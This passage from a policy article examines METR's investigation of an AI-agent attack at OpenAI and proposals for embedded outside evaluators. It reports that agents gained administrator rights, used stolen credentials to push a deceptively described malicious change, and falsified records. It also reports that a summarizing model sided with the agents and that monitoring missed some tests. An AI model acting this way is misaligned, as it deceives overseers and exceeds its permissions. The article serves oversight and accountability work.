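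Without direct access to infrastructure data, METR could not fully rule out that agents had tampered with the evidence. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so agents could have changed or deleted messages first. METR considers this unlikely because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to delete anything, but it had no transcripts from those later days. It found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and it expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some cases it already knew about.

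The heavy use of AI for the analysis is a more general problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarize them, then checked what they could.

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated how worrying the behavior was. METR did not catch the model lying,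 but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

This matters most for the findings on motive and concealment, which depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning. METR warns that its anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how well they coordinated. A second reading by another developer's model would have been useful, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

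### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so the public version paraphrases some of them. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

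OpenAI had taken part in the Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier on terms that look more generous, since METR could publish it without the company's approval. The later report contained more embarrassing material, so a company with the right to redact would be more tempted to use it.

METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It took no payment, but it acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, but its admission gives readers reason to trust the report's figures more than its tone, and to read its praise of OpenAI's openness with some caution.

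### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has reported that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began. High coverage doesn't guarantee much, because a very small share of traffic can include some of the most dangerous activity.

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It also slowed development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The attack probably prompted these changes more than METR's report did, because OpenAI had its own investigation under way and METR's agreement kept METR from assessing the repairs.

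The investigation may have helped lead to another visit. On October 22 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. The tests addressed whether the company's safeguards work, one of the questions the July agreement had excluded.

### The September proposal

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, set out terms for making such visits routine. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as intended throughout training and use.

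Evaluators would have parity of access, meaning the same access as employees who assess similar risks or, where appropriate, senior researchers working on model behavior. The company would grant requests for further relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Parity would have given the investigators at OpenAI direct access to more data, but not to the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI's own researchers had no access to it.

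The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, covering their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company could correct errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The evaluators would control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

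A named senior employee would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish its plans and explain why it rejected any recommendation. Charnock and colleagues also want a way to refer serious cases to a government body, but expect this to be difficult to set up while assessments are voluntary.

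| | September proposal | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Continuous | Three weeks | Six days |
| Evaluators | Enough for the expertise needed | One | Three |
| Subject | Monitoring, agent controls and model behavior | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Seven questions about one incident |
| Company's power to redact | Narrow, with important redactions disclosed | Some context removed without marking each omission | Any non-public information beyond scope and terms |
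| Public reporting | Detailed, at least quarterly | A post, then part of a wider report | One detailed report |

Permanent inspectors are common in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors have legal authority, and a company can't decline to invite them back after a critical report. METR's footnote shows that even a short voluntary visit creates some pressure to be kind. Charnock et al. recognize that long-term proximity could increase that pressure, and suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings periodically.

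They also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings if it disclosed that the assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade a nervous developer to participate, but it would remove most of the assessment's value to the public. They conclude that companies should guarantee not to block findings.

They also acknowledge that under voluntary assessment, developers that let evaluators in risk bad publicity and lawsuits that developers who refuse avoid. A legal requirement would reduce this disadvantage. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, but this is much narrower than a permanent presence.

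### What the companies have promised and done

The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the company and payments that depend on the results. These conditions concern the evaluator's independence, and an evaluator could meet them after seeing very little. The September proposal adds detailed requirements on access, frequency and the company's response.

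METR's work at OpenAI meets the condition on payment because METR took no fee and used the free credits to analyze OpenAI's own data. The work is harder to reconcile with full editorial control, because OpenAI could remove any non-public fact.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. How much the company could withhold depends heavily on what counts as commercially sensitive, since evidence that a product is unsafe could drive customers away. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like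 access.

By early November, the published work still came from separate engagements. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and completed the October exercise at OpenAI. It had not published a report from a permanent team at either company. Anthropic's promise of such a team is recent, and recruiting and vetting its members takes time, so the lack of a report is not evidence that the company has abandoned the promise.

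### Where universities stand

METR and Redwood filled all six places in the March, summer and October investigations. No university sent an investigator to any of the three, although academics have helped write the proposed rules and the September paper has co-authors at Harvard and Stanford. Developers choose whom to admit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's approach as inviting external experts, and even under the EU's code of practice the developer selects the evaluators.

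METR had advantages that few university groups could match. It had already worked with both companies, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. It could also sign an agreement and start work the same day, while a university's lawyers might need weeks to review the contract. Security is another obstacle for academics, and even METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. One involved a stolen key to publicly available models, though METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Academics could avoid part of this problem by working on company laptops in the company's offices.

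The contract would be hardest on students. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards a developer might require, including background checks, confidentiality agreements, a ban on taking copies off site, and review of the evaluator's notes by lawyers. A doctoral student under these terms might be unable to show her examiners the data behind her thesis. If a journal's reviewers asked for another analysis, she would need the company to let her back in.

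She might also have to wait before taking a job at the company or one of its competitors. Certain senior US bank examiners face an equivalent restriction for a year. An established professor could accept such a wait fairly easily, but it could exclude a new graduate from many of the jobs she had trained for.

The terms OpenAI set in July would fit poorly with university rules that forbid sponsors to veto research, since a right to remove any non-public information could let a company remove a paper's main finding. A university could more easily accept the September proposal, because it protects the evaluators' control of the text. Before a student started, the university would still need to settle which results she could use and how long any review could take.

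Academics could join without running the whole assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise. For example, a psychiatrist could spend a month with an embedded team examining how a chatbot's detectors handle suicidal users, while the auditing organization dealt with security and contracts. The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The September proposal's minimum scope focuses on companies' internal use of AI, so on its own it would leave most questions about harm to customers unexamined.

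### Free use and permission to investigate

Companies do give academics free use of models. OpenAI and Google did so for the Stanford-led study of donated chat logs, and developers provide credits through the National AI Research Resource. These credits pay for queries, which may be all a chemist needs to search the literature with a model.

A researcher who studies the model's failures also needs permission to provoke dangerous answers, a version of the model that stays available, and often records of how people actually use it. A company could give away millions of dollars in credits without providing any of these.

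In the OpenAI investigation, METR had free use of GPT-5.6 Sol from the start, but the model's cybersecurity filters initially interfered with reading records of an attack. OpenAI gave METR a version without those filters and eventually raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An academic with ordinary credits would have faced both restrictions and had no transcripts to analyze.

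Six days of analysis used about $400,000 in credits, as much as some research grants provide over several years. If a company releases records on this scale to universities, few of them will be able to use the data unless the company also helps pay for the computing.

### Government limits on access

Governments can block access that a company is willing to give. In June 2026 an order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. University research groups commonly include doctoral students and postdocs from several countries. Under such an order, a group must either exclude some of its members or study an older model, and a colleague abroad can't repeat the group's tests on the newer one. The restriction depends on nationality, so a good security record or a careful research plan doesn't help.

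In September, access limits also kept models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with specialist staff and an established role in testing models before release. The decision was reversed in October, but a delay of even a few weeks can mean that testing finishes after a model's release, too late to warn its first users.

The institute has had trouble even with models it was allowed to test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity attempt to misuse the model for cyberattacks. The institute had the expertise to check that claim but would have needed the final configuration early enough to test it before launch.
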